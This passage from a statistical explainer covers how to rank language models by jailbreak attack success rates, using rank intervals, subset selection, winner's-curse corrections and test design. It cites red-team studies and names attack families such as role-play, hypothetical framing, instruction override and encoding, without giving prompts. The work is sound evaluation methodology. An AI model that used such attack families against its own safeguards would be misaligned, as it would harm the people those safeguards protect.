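The column for one model chosen in advance is for someone who cares only about that model's rank. C's developer, for example, has only five comparisons to correct for, so the threshold falls to 2.58 standard errors. A then counts as significantly better than C and E as significantly worse, which narrows C's interval from 1–5 to 2–4. The 95% applies to C's interval alone, so a developer who calculated all six intervals this way could not claim 95% confidence that all of them were correct.

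Al Mohamad and colleagues criticise earlier work for making this mistake with Holm's method. The earlier work corrected each institution's comparisons separately, which is enough for one institution's rank but not for a whole ranking. The reader also has to choose the model before seeing the results, so this column doesn't help someone who picks A because it came first. Methods for finding only the best model deal with that problem separately.

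Holm's method found two more significant pairs than Bonferroni's, but those extra pairs don't by themselves justify narrower rank intervals. A rank interval depends on the direction of each difference, and Holm's method in its usual form is designed to prevent false claims that a difference exists. Mogstad and colleagues say that little is known about how often step-by-step methods get the direction wrong, so they treat "A is better than C" and "C is better than A" as separate claims, which makes 30 claims for six models. Holm's method applied to those 30 claims finds the same eight pairs as Bonferroni's, so the intervals stay the same.

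Al Mohamad and colleagues summarise a ranking by its "rankability", the share of pairs whose true values differ. Simultaneous rank intervals give a lower limit for rankability, which is the share of pairs that the data separate. For A to F, this limit is 8 out of 15, or 53%.

A low figure doesn't always mean that the test was too small. When Al Mohamad and colleagues ranked 61 Dutch hospitals by deaths within 30 days of surgery on the aorta, the intervals covered nearly every rank and the lower limit was about 1%, even after a refinement that makes the method less cautious. A separate test also showed no sign that the hospitals differed (p = 0.95). The same hospitals differed much more when ranked by the type of surgery they used, and only seven could have been first.

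### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Many charts show a confidence interval for each model and leave readers to check whether the intervals overlap. The intervals for A (9.2 to 14.8%) and C (14.6 to 21.4%) overlap slightly, yet a direct comparison of the two models gave a p-value of 0.008.

Requiring two 95% intervals not to overlap is stricter than testing the difference at the 5% level. If the two standard errors are s₁ and s₂, the intervals are separate only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 1.96(s₁ + s₂). A test of the difference requires a gap of only 1.96√(s₁² + s₂²), which is always smaller. With equal standard errors, requiring separate intervals is like testing the difference at the 0.6% level.

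Goldstein and Spiegelhalter therefore used shorter intervals in some of their charts. When the standard errors are equal, these intervals extend about 1.39 standard errors to either side, and the difference between two estimates is significant at the 5% level exactly when their intervals don't overlap. When the standard errors are unequal, the 5% level holds only on average over all pairs. They considered these intervals suitable for parents choosing between two or three local schools, but the intervals don't correct for all the comparisons in a full ranking.

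Relying on overlap also makes rank intervals wider. Mogstad and colleagues describe a method by Klein, Wright and Wieczorek that starts with simultaneous intervals for the individual scores and separates two scores only if their intervals don't overlap. In simulations, it generally gave much wider rank intervals than a method based on the differences between scores. The effect is small for A to F. With Bonferroni's correction for the six scores, A's interval becomes 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 3, D's becomes 1 to 5 instead of 2 to 5, and the others don't change.

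### Ranks when the attack families are the sample

The rank intervals for A to F so far apply to the five attacks in the test. If the attack families are treated as a sample too, the difference between A and C has a standard error of 4.6 points. Suppose this figure is the same for every pair and the tester estimated it from all six models. With six models and five families, the estimate has (6 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 20 degrees of freedom.

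Bonferroni's threshold is then 3.33 standard errors, or about 15.3 points. F's success rate is 21 to 28 points above those of A, B, C and D, so F is significantly worse than all four. F's rate is 15 points above E's, just short of the threshold, and no other pair differs significantly. The rank intervals are 1 to 5 for A, B, C and D, 1 to 6 for E, and 5 to 6 for F.

Tukey's threshold is lower, at about 14.5 points, and would put F alone in last place. That conclusion is weak because it depends on which of two reasonable corrections the tester used, so the safer claim is that F is one of the two least robust models. Neither method gives useful information about the order of the other five models.

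### A study of seven models

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), which tested seven small open models, clearly shows the difference between these kinds of ranking. Each model received the same 250 prompts, 50 from each of five families: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, attempts to override the model's instructions, and obfuscation, which includes encoding and translation. Direct requests are not jailbreaks, but the study includes them in its overall rates. A language model judged one response to each prompt, and both full and partial help counted as success.

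The researchers found a significant difference for 14 of the 21 pairs. They did not correct for multiple comparisons because, they said, the study was exploratory. Their published success rates are enough to check the effect of a correction. Ordinary tests of the difference between two proportions give the same 14 pairs. Thirteen remain significant if the false discovery rate is limited to 5%, and nine do under Bonferroni's, Holm's or Tukey's method.

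Six of the nine compare Mistral-7B with the other models. The remaining three compare Llama-3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-3.2-3B with each of the other two Llama models. The rank intervals below use the Bonferroni correction.

| Model | Attack success rate | Rank interval for these five families | Rank interval with families as the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 6 |
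| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 1 to 5 | 1 to 6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 1 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 2 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 3 to 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 7 | 7 |

The last column comes from the success rates by family. After allowing for model and family averages, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 12 points. This gives a standard error of 7.7 points for the difference between two models and a Bonferroni threshold of about 26 points. Mistral's rate is at least 31 points above every other model's, but the other six are all within 14 points of one another, less than the difference of about 16 points needed to distinguish two models even without any correction.

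Correction therefore makes no difference to the claim about jailbreaks in general, which is limited by the number of attack families tested. For example, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B are 13.6 points apart, with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0004 for the five families tested. Nearly all of that gap comes from hypothetical framing, which succeeded 18% of the time against Llama-3-8B and 82% against Llama-3.2-3B. In each of the other four families, the two models' rates differ by at most 4 points. A tester who had left out hypothetical framing would have found almost no difference between them.

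The 26-point threshold is rough because this calculation assumes that the variation is about the same for every model and family, when hypothetical framing clearly separates the models far more than direct requests do. The comparisons for the five tested families are also approximate, because they treat the seven models' results as independent, although all of them received the same prompts. Niloy and Rahaman offer the individual responses and verdicts on request, which would allow a paired analysis.

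None of the rank intervals accounts for the judge's mistakes, which could be large here. A second judge, which searched for refusal phrases, gave Llama-3.1-8B the highest attack success rate of the seven models, at 40.8%. But it counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1's refusals as successes because they contained curly apostrophes and it recognised only straight ones. It also tended to count confused attempts at decoding as successes.

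The first judge was given only the first 500 characters of each response, and in a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than the judge had reported. When only full help counts as success, Mistral still has the highest rate, at 8.8%, but the other six models have between one and seven successes each in 250 attempts, too few to rank them. Mistral's last place is the most believable result in the study, though under the second judge's count it comes second to last, tied with Llama-3.2-3B and just behind Llama-3.1-8B.

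### Rank intervals on AI leaderboards

FAR.AI's results show that a ranking of a few models can be well supported. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by more than five standard errors in how many of FAR.AI's random variants were universal jailbreaks, however much their results overlap. Both are significantly worse than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after correction for all six pairwise comparisons. For variants drawn in this way, the simultaneous rank intervals are 1 to 2 for both Claude and GPT, 3 for Gemini and 4 for Grok.

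By 2024, Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, had begun to account for uncertainty in its ranks. It gave each model a rank of 1 plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. This is the lower limit of a rank interval, or the best rank the model could plausibly hold, except that the rule checks whether intervals overlap instead of testing the difference between models. Several models can share first place under this rule, which is better than separating them by a fraction of a point. But a model with few votes has a wide interval, so it can get a better rank than it deserves. Publishing the upper limit too would show how low its true rank might be.

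Votes need a different calculation from success rates, because a model's score depends on which opponents it faced. The usual approach, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each chatbot a score θ and assumes that chatbot i beats chatbot j with probability

e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

*Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2022) presents rank intervals for this kind of data and for choices among more than two options. Fan, Lou and colleagues also start from simultaneous intervals for differences between scores, and they proved that their rank intervals are narrower than those from an earlier Bonferroni-based method. Their method could rank models in a jailbreak contest where people judge which of two responses is more harmful, although it would measure relative harm instead of an attack success rate.

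### Whether correction is too strict

Niloy and Rahaman's reason for not correcting is common. In exploratory work, missing a real difference may do more harm than following up a false one, and correction makes real differences harder to find. If the true success rates against A and C were 12% and 18%, a test with 500 independent attempts per model would have about a 76% chance of finding a significant difference. Bonferroni's correction would lower that chance to 39% for six models and 7% for 54.

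Correcting for multiple comparisons can also seem arbitrary. Adding 48 unrelated models to the ranking doesn't change the evidence about A and C, yet the difference between them may stop being significant. A customer who can use only A or C, and decided to compare them before seeing the results, has no reason to care about the other models. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter make the same allowance for parents with only a few schools to choose from.

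These are good arguments for reporting uncorrected comparisons, but not for using them to support a ranking. The customer makes one claim, while the publisher of a ranking makes a claim about every pair. A reader who scans the table for the most striking gap has in effect compared every pair too. If a study is exploratory, its significant pairs are leads for another test, and controlling the false discovery rate is usually better than making no correction. In the seven-model study, this would have removed only one of the 14 significant pairs, Gemma2-9B against Llama-3.1-8B.

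A publisher can serve both kinds of reader by publishing simultaneous rank intervals with the ranking and releasing the result of every attempt. The customer can then make a paired comparison of A and C without correcting for comparisons that don't matter to the decision.

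## Naming the most robust model

Many readers of a ranking only want to know which model is best. Statisticians have been developing methods for this problem, known as ranking and selection, since the 1950s. Picking the best model takes fewer comparisons than ranking them all, so the same data can give a more precise answer.

### Planning a test to find the best model

*A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations* (Bechhofer, 1954) shows how to plan a test that picks the best of several options. The tester chooses δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, and P*, the required probability of picking the best option when it leads every other by at least δ. These two choices determine the sample size.

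The tester needs δ because no sample size is large enough to separate models that are almost equal. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) explains that when two options tie for first place, a test can't keep both false claims and missed discoveries rare. Bechhofer avoided the problem by guaranteeing nothing about differences smaller than δ. P* must also exceed 1/k for k options, since a random pick succeeds that often.

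For two models with n attempts each, suppose the result of a single attempt has variance σ². The measured difference then has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and the better model comes out ahead with probability

P(correct selection) = Φ(δ / (σ√(2/n)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Setting this equal to P* and solving for n gives

n = 2σ²z² / δ²

where z is the value at which Φ(z) = P*. For success rates of 12% and 14%, like those of models A and B in the invented test, σ² is about 0.113. If δ is 2 points and P* is 95%, z is 1.645 and n is 2 × 0.113 × 1.645² / 0.02², or about 1,530 attempts per model.

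A test with an 80% chance of finding the same difference statistically significant would need about 4,400 attempts. Selecting the model that scores better takes fewer, because the better model only has to come out ahead by any margin. But selection doesn't establish that the two models really differ.

With more than two models, the best one has to beat several others at once. Bechhofer's method sets the sample size for the hardest case, in which every other model is exactly δ worse. For six models, with the same δ and P*, this takes about 2,800 attempts per model.

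If the true lead is smaller than δ, the tester may well pick the wrong model, but that model will be less than δ worse than the best. *Ranking and Selection with Covariates for Personalized Decision Making* (2017) calls picking any option this close to the best "good selection", as opposed to correct selection. Fabian's *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means* (1962) showed that a tester can make a stronger claim about the chosen option than Bechhofer's without lowering the probability that the claim is correct.

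The invented test had only 500 attempts per model, and its standard error is 2.13 points. If A truly leads B by 2 points, A has an 83% chance, or Φ(0.94), of coming out ahead on the five attacks in the test. If the attack families are treated as the sample, the standard error is 4.6 points and the chance falls to 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Unlimited requests with the same number of families would raise the chance only to about 69%.

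### A subset that contains the best model

Someone reading a published ranking can't choose the sample size. Subset selection, a method the statistician Shanti Gupta developed, works with the existing data and selects a group of models instead of one. The group contains the best model with a probability of at least, say, 95%, whatever the true rates are. The group gets smaller as the data improve. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) uses the same approach for trials that record only which algorithm won, and traces that version to a 1967 paper by Gupta and Nagel.

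A simple way to form the subset is to remove every model that is significantly worse than some other model. The threshold for "significantly" depends on how many comparisons could remove the best model by mistake. Suppose A is the best of the six. It is removed only if one of the other five appears significantly better, so only five of the 15 pairwise comparisons can cause the error.

De Heide (2026) explains in *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* why five comparisons matter even though only one model can be best. The claim "A is the best model" combines five statements, one for each rival, and a mistake about any of them is enough to reject the claim. The same count appears in research on best-arm identification, where an algorithm decides as it goes which options to keep testing.

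Bonferroni's correction sets the level for each of the five comparisons at 1%. The tests can be one-sided because the best model is removed only if a rival looks better. The threshold is then 2.33 standard errors. C is 2.67 standard errors behind A, and D, E and F are further behind, so all four are removed. B is 0.94 behind, so the subset is A and B.

Under the simultaneous rank intervals, which use 15 two-sided comparisons and a threshold of 2.94 standard errors, C could also be first. Selecting a subset of models that may include the best requires a lower threshold than ranking them all, and the gap grows with the number of models. For 54 models, the threshold is about 3.11 standard errors for a subset and 4.14 for a full ranking.

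With families as the sample, the one-sided threshold is 2.53 standard errors, or about 11.6 points. B, C and D are within that distance of A, so the subset is A, B, C and D. It excludes E, which is 13 points behind, but gives a buyer little help choosing among the other four.

### How much worse the choice could be

A subset doesn't show how much a buyer could lose by choosing the wrong member. In the 1980s, Jason Hsu developed multiple comparisons with the best, which gives each option an interval for its difference from the best of the others. As *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025) explains, the intervals are all correct at once with the stated probability.

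The table gives the results of Hsu's method for the six models, using the same thresholds as for the subsets. A positive number means the model is worse than the best of the other five, and a negative number means it is better.

| Model | Distance for these five attacks | Distance with families as the sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.9 to 2.9 points | −13.6 to 9.6 points |
| B | −2.9 to 6.9 points | −9.6 to 13.6 points |
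| C | 0 to 11.2 points | −5.6 to 17.6 points |
| D | 0 to 12.3 points | −4.6 to 18.6 points |
| E | 0 to 18.6 points | 0 to 24.6 points |
| F | 0 to 34.1 points | 0 to 39.6 points |

A model is ruled out of first place if its interval starts at 0, so the table also contains both subsets. A's interval would have to end at 0 to establish A as the winner. It ends at 2.9, so a buyer who picks A gives up at most 2.9 points on attacks like those in the test. A buyer who considers 3 points unimportant can choose A, even though the data don't show whether A or B is better. For jailbreaks in general, the possible loss is almost 10 points.

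### The model confidence set

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, reach a similar kind of subset by elimination:

1. Test whether all the remaining models are equally good.
2. If the test rejects this, remove the model with the worst result and go back to step 1.
3. If it doesn't, stop and report the models that remain.

The method was designed for economic forecasts, but it works for anything with a measurable loss, such as a model's rate of harmful responses. The original test uses bootstrapping. With Tukey's thresholds instead, the method removes F, E, D and C in turn and stops at A and B. With families as the sample, it removes only F. A and E are then 13 points apart, just short of the 13.8 needed to reject equality among the five remaining models, so E stays in the set, although the one-sided comparisons excluded it.

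If several models tie for first place, the model confidence set contains all of them at least 95% of the time, whereas Gupta's subset only has to contain one of them that often. But the proof of this guarantee assumes a large sample. For a claim about jailbreaks in general, the sample is the attack families, and five are too few to rely on the guarantee.

Each model also gets a p-value, the largest that the method has produced by the time it would remove that model. A model belongs to the 95% set if its p-value is at least 0.05. For the five attacks in the test, B's p-value is 0.35 and C's is about 0.02. Hansen and colleagues warn that a model's p-value isn't the probability that it is the best.

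*The Model Confidence Set* counts it as a strength that weak data leave many models in the set. One of its examples compares forecasts of US inflation in two periods. The set was small for the period when inflation moved a lot, but large for the later, calmer period, which contained much less information about which forecasts were best. A jailbreak test has the same difficulty if its attacks hardly ever succeed, because every robust model then stays in the set. The method also can't assess models that the tester left out. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends it to results that arrive over time, which would suit a regularly updated leaderboard.

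### The winner's curse

Even if A is the most robust model, its true success rate is probably higher than 12%. A model is more likely to come first when luck has lowered its measured rate, so the lowest rate in a table tends to be too low. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) describe this winner's curse in *Inference on Winners*. It affects anyone who chooses among options by their estimated results, and they use the choice of a job-training programme as an example.

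For two models, the average size of the error has a simple formula. If their true rates differ by Δ and the measured difference has a standard error of s, the leader's measured rate is too low by an average of

s × φ(Δ/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For a true difference of 2 points, this is about 0.5 points when the attacks are fixed and 1.7 points when the families are a sample. More rivals make it worse. If all six models were equally robust, the lowest measured rate would be too low by nearly 2 points on average for fixed attacks, and by about 4 with families as the sample.

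Andrews and colleagues correct for this by asking how the winner's result would vary among the tests it won. B's measured rate was 14%, so A could have come first only with a measured rate below 14%. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes this distribution as a truncated normal, a bell curve cut off at one end. For the five attacks in the test, using it raises the estimate of A's rate from 12.0% to 12.2% and widens the 95% interval from 9.2–14.8% to 9.2–16.4%.

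The correction is much larger when the families are treated as the sample. If each model's rate has a standard error of 3.25 points (4.6/√2), the estimate for A rises to about 14.6%, with an interval from 6 to 32%. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) calls this the exploding interval problem. It arises when the winner is barely ahead, because the data fit both a good model and a much worse one that scored well by chance.

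Simultaneous intervals for all six rates avoid such extremes, and they account for the choice of winner because they cover whichever model comes first. Model A's interval runs from 8.2% to 15.8% for the five attacks, and from about 3% to 21% when the attack families are treated as the sample. Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid that combines the two approaches and keeps the interval from becoming extremely wide. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid stays wider than an ordinary interval even when the winner is far ahead and needs no correction.

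A tester can also choose the winner with half of the requests and estimate its rate from the other half. This is easy to explain and removes the bias from lucky requests, but the choice is less reliable because it uses less data. Splitting the requests doesn't remove the bias from lucky attacks, since both halves use the same five attack families. Removing that bias would require testing the winner with families that weren't used to choose it.

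Low-ranked entries in a table have the opposite bias, because luck makes them look worse than they are. F's 40% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, though F is so far behind E that any bias should be small. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) provides estimates corrected for such bias at every position in a league table.

### What happens on unfamiliar requests

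Bhatti and Vaddina measured how well a model chosen on one set of requests performs on another. They used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories, and counted a response as harmful if either of two AI judges labeled it harmful. They divided the categories into five groups and set aside each group in turn for testing.

Choosing the model with the lowest harm rate on the test group itself gave an average harm rate of 0.0%, while choosing by results on the other categories gave 11.3%. Only the second method is possible in practice, because a buyer has to choose before seeing the requests the model will face.

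The researchers picked a model again for each group, so the 0.0% is not any single model's rate. The safest single model over all 393 requests had a harm rate of 3.3%. Someone who reads that rate from a table and expects it to hold on new categories would still be off by about 8 points.

When the researchers split the requests at random, so that the same categories could appear on both sides of the split, the gap between the two choices was about 3 points. Most of the 11-point gap therefore seems to come from the change of categories. The researchers also compared models in pairs. With new categories, the model that had looked safer was the worse one 21% of the time, by an average of 20 points. With random splits, this happened 6% of the time, by an average of 4 points.

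The gap has two parts, optimism and regret. Optimism, also called the winner's curse, is the amount by which the lowest measured rate understates the lowest true rate. Regret is the extra harm from choosing a model that isn't the best for the new requests. With k models and n independent test requests, optimism averages at most √(ln k / 2n). Here that limit is 15.5 points, more than the whole gap, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The comparison with random splits is better evidence that unfamiliar categories matter.

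The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. It was 1.2 points when only a GPT model's verdicts were counted and 9.2 when only a Llama model's were. Copyright requests also had a large influence. For pairs of models, new categories added 4.1 points to the gap, but only 1.1 when copyright requests were excluded. Zhang found that this kind of request was the most sensitive to a judge's instructions.

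These categories are also kinds of harm, not attack families. The closest evidence on attacks comes from HarmBench, where Bhatti and Vaddina held out whole groups of attacks. For pairs of models, the gap was about 0.2 points, compared with 0.1 for random splits. It averaged about 0.4 when they grouped the attacks differently. These gaps are far smaller than the 4.5 points for new categories of harm. But choosing between two random models is often easy because one is clearly weaker, so the result is less reassuring for a buyer choosing among close rivals at the top of a table.

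### Picking from the top of a table

A is still the best choice for a buyer with no other information if every model had the same test, even though the winner's curse makes its 12% rate too optimistic. Picking the model with the lowest rate is less safe if some models had far fewer attempts, because a small test is more likely to produce a very low rate by luck.

The buyer shouldn't pay much extra for A, though, because the data don't show that it resists jailbreaks better than B. If B is cheaper or does its job better, B is a reasonable choice. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the subset contains both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which tied at zero, so a buyer has to choose between them on other grounds.

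One such ground is how often a model refuses harmless requests. The model with the lowest harm rate in Bhatti and Vaddina's study refused them 1.62 times as often as the median model, ranking 37th of 44. Its exact rank is uncertain, because only one model was in both judges' top five for handling harmless requests. The judges also disagreed about which model was safest, although three models were in both of their top fives for safety.

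A buyer who has narrowed the choice to a few models can test them on the requests and attacks they expect in the intended use. The new results will be free of the winner's curse from the original table if the buyer reports every shortlisted model's rate rather than only the lowest.

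## Sample sizes and designs that support a claim

A tester who settles on a claim before starting can calculate how much data it needs. The calculation depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, the significance level and the power, which is the chance of finding a significant difference if the gap is real. At the usual 5% level and 80% power, the number of independent attempts per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

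where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

A tester needs 7.85 × 0.253 / 0.06², or about 550, attempts per model to distinguish 12% from 18%, the rates of models A and C in the invented test. Distinguishing 12% from 14% takes about 4,400 per model, because the formula divides by the square of the gap, so the number of attempts rises quickly as the gap shrinks.

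Sending the same attempts to both models can reduce the number of attempts needed. Miller's version of the formula for this case replaces the part in square brackets with the variance of the paired differences. If 40 of 500 attempts succeed against both A and C, about 300 attempts per model are enough. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The jailbreak datasets that Beyer and colleagues describe have 100 to 500 requests. With one attempt per request and no pairing, two models with rates near 15% must differ by about 12 points to be reliably distinguished with 150 requests, or by about 6 points with 500.

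### How many attack families a general claim needs

If the claim covers jailbreaks in general, the attack families are the sample, and the formula becomes

K ≈ 7.85 × (s / gap)²

where K is the number of families and s is the standard deviation, across families, of the difference between the two models' rates. For A and C, s is 10.3 points with 100 requests per family. Using the t distribution adds about two families to the result. A 6-point gap then takes about 25 families, and a 2-point gap about 210.

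These numbers depend heavily on the model-by-attack interaction, which has a standard deviation of about 9 points for A and C. The table shows how many families the tester would need if that standard deviation were half or twice as large.

| True gap | Half the interaction | Interaction as estimated | Double the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 90 | 210 | 690 |
| 6 points | 12 | 25 | 79 |
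| 10 points | 6 | 11 | 30 |

Detecting a 6-point gap could take anywhere from 10 to almost 200 families, because s could be about 6 to 30 points. It's safer to run a pilot with all the models before fixing the design. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* describes the same approach of estimating the variances from one study and then projecting how precise other designs would be.

The next table lists the smallest designs for several claims, using the same variances throughout. Attempts are per model and unpaired.

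| Claim | Minimum design |
|---|---|
| These five attacks work less often against A than C, a pair chosen in advance | 550 attempts |
| The same claim, as one of 15 comparisons in a ranking | 1,000 attempts |
| These five attacks work less often against A than B | 4,400 attempts |
| One model resists jailbreaks in general 20 points better than another | 5 families, 100 requests each |
| A resists jailbreaks in general better than C | 25 families, 100 requests each |
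| The same claim, as one of 15 comparisons in a ranking | 46 families, 100 requests each |
| A resists jailbreaks in general better than B | 210 families, 100 requests each |

Picking the best of six models takes less data than proving that it is better than the others. By Bechhofer's method, about 130 attack families would give a 95% chance of picking the best model if it leads the others by at least 2 points.

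The largest designs are limited more by the number of distinct attack families than by money. Timm and colleagues' random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, calculated by multiplying their average cost per universal jailbreak by the number they found. Each search made at least 40,000 attempts, so an attempt cost at most about 13 cents. At that price, the 21,000 attempts in the last row would cost less than $3,000 per model. But the tester would also need 210 distinct attack families. FAR.AI lists 23 core strategies, and the MLCommons taxonomy has 17 mechanisms. Too few kinds of attack are therefore known today to support a general claim about a 2-point gap, unless the interaction is far smaller than in this example.

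### Dividing a fixed budget

More requests per family reduce the error until the interaction dominates it. For A and C, the request variance is about 2,415 squared points and the interaction variance about 82, so the two contribute equally to the error at about 30 requests per family (2,415/82). Beyond a few hundred requests per family, adding more reduces the error very little. The next table gives the designs that would detect a 6-point gap.

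| Requests per family | Families needed | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 720 |
| 30 | 37 | 1,110 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 300 | 22 | 6,600 |
| Unlimited | 20 | Unlimited |

If families cost nothing to add, the cheapest design would use as many as possible, with one request each. In practice someone has to find each attack, implement it and check that it works. Suppose that adding a family costs as much as c attempts on each model. A budget then buys K families in proportion to 1/(c + n), where n is the number of requests per family. The variance of the difference is therefore proportional to

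(82 + 2,415/n) × (c + n)

This is smallest when n = √(c × 2,415/82), or about 5.4√c. The best number of requests per family is about 54 if a new family costs as much as 100 attempts, and about 170 if it costs as much as 1,000.

If a test uses only a few requests per attack family, each family should have different requests. Seventy-two families with ten requests each would then cover 720 requests. If the tester reused the same ten for every family, any advantage that model A happened to have on them would affect every family's result. All the models should still receive the same combinations of attack family and request.

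Repeated responses to the same request are usually the lowest priority, because new requests reduce the error more for the same number of attempts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar result for tests of AI judges, where part of the noise depends only on the total number of calls.

Collecting several responses to each request makes sense when requests are expensive to write. FAR.AI, for example, had two outside experts rate each of its 180 technical requests. The best number of responses per request is √[(cost of a request / cost of an attempt) × (variance between responses to the same request / variance between requests)]. If a request costs as much as ten attempts and the two variances are equal, that is about three. The gains shrink quickly. In one of Miller's examples, two responses per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and unlimited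 responses would cut it by only two thirds.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tried this kind of planning on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in a small pilot, so the plan was to add new questions first and, once those ran out, new wordings of the prompt. This roughly halved the error. Adding only questions brought no further improvement once they had all been used.

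Anyone who repeats requests should check that each response is newly generated. When *Ask Which, Not How Good* had AI judges score the same answers several times, 99.8% of the repeats at first returned stored copies of earlier responses, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

The same study found that if a single judge favours some systems over others, adding questions doesn't remove the bias. On one benchmark, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77, and no number of questions would have brought a single judge to a generalizability coefficient of 0.80. Those figures include a deliberately weak judge, and the benchmark measured the quality of answers rather than harm. With only current judges, one was enough on three of the four sets of questions.

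### Design choices that make a comparison fair

Every model should face the same attacks and requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers three Anthropic models and four attack families, but only two of the families were used on all three models. Attacks from those two families succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. That order may well be right for these attacks, but two families are close to useless as evidence about jailbreaks in general, because a 95% confidence interval based on two values uses a t multiplier of 12.7, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples.

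Testing every model with the same attacks can still be unfair if the tester developed those attacks against one of the models. Maple and colleagues meant to exclude any model that had helped to create the attacks, but discovered after testing that one attack had used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which was also in the ranking. They had also used this model to choose attack configurations. They kept it in the ranking and calculated that dropping that attack would not change the model's grade.

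Testers should declare their groups of attacks, or strata, and the weight of each group before testing. If they then draw variants at random within each group, the results can support claims about untested variants. For agents that use tools, the strata should also separate attacks by where their text appears, since *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* found that moving the text reversed the order of many pairs of models. Testers who prefer to use the strongest variants can select them on separate requests, as Maple and colleagues did with about 15 development prompts that they left out of the final test.

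Some attack families should stay hidden from developers. MLCommons keeps its whole attack set private so that companies can't train against it. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a new NIST programme also tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images and text. Hiding whole families, rather than only the wording of familiar attacks, shows whether a defence works on ideas the developer didn't prepare for and not just on other versions of the same idea. This is closer to what people mean by robustness. Outsiders can't inspect hidden attacks, so a publisher could release each family after a year or two and replace it.

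Naming the comparisons in advance reduces the amount of data needed. In the example, a pair chosen beforehand needs 550 attempts per model, compared with 1,000 for the same pair in a full ranking. Niloy and Rahaman compared all 21 pairs of their seven models without correcting for multiple comparisons. They could have made a firmer claim about two or three pairs named beforehand.

Attempt budgets and the settings that affect them should also be equal. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. When Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on one model with several reasonable configurations, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% with no system message. FAR.AI allowed responses of up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but only 8,192 from Gemini. This probably had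 little effect, because fewer than 0.1% of the responses under the lower limit seemed to have been cut off.

Checking a judge's accuracy requires a separate labelled sample for each model. If a judge wrongly counts about 5% of failed attempts as successes, estimating that rate to within 2 points takes 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 460 labelled failures per model. With 100 labelled failures, the margin is more than 4 points, which is large compared with a 6-point gap. Maple and colleagues had 859 labelled responses from 12 systems, or about 72 per system. Nine people labelled 40 of the responses to check how well they agreed, and one person labelled the rest. None of the responses came from two attacks that the benchmark added later.

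Finally, publishers should release the result of every attempt, though they can leave out any harmful text. For each attempt, a file could list codes for the model, family, variant and request, along with the judge's verdict. Readers could then pair the results, measure the interaction and compare only the models they care about.

### Stopping early and dropping weak models

A tester can save attempts by checking the results along the way and stopping early, but each check is another chance for luck to produce a significant difference. If a tester compares two equally robust models after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single check at the end.

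Stricter limits fix this. Pocock's method uses the same limit at every look, which for five looks is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the last look. It stops the test early only when the difference is very large, but it barely raises the maximum for A and C, from about 550 attempts per model to about 570.

Best-arm identification applies the same idea to finding the best of several options with as few attempts as possible. Successive elimination is one of its simplest methods:

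1. Make a batch of attempts on every remaining model.
2. Remove each model that is clearly worse than the current leader, using limits that allow for all the looks and comparisons.
3. Repeat until one model remains or the budget runs out.

If the limit is 3 standard errors and the measured rates match the true ones, F would drop out after about 40 attempts, E after 160, D after 480 and C after 630. Separating A from B would take about 5,100 attempts on each. The total is about 11,500 attempts, compared with 30,600 if all six models received 5,100. Nearly 90% of the 11,500 attempts go to A and B, so a tester who considers a 2-point difference unimportant should set a rule for stopping and declaring a tie.

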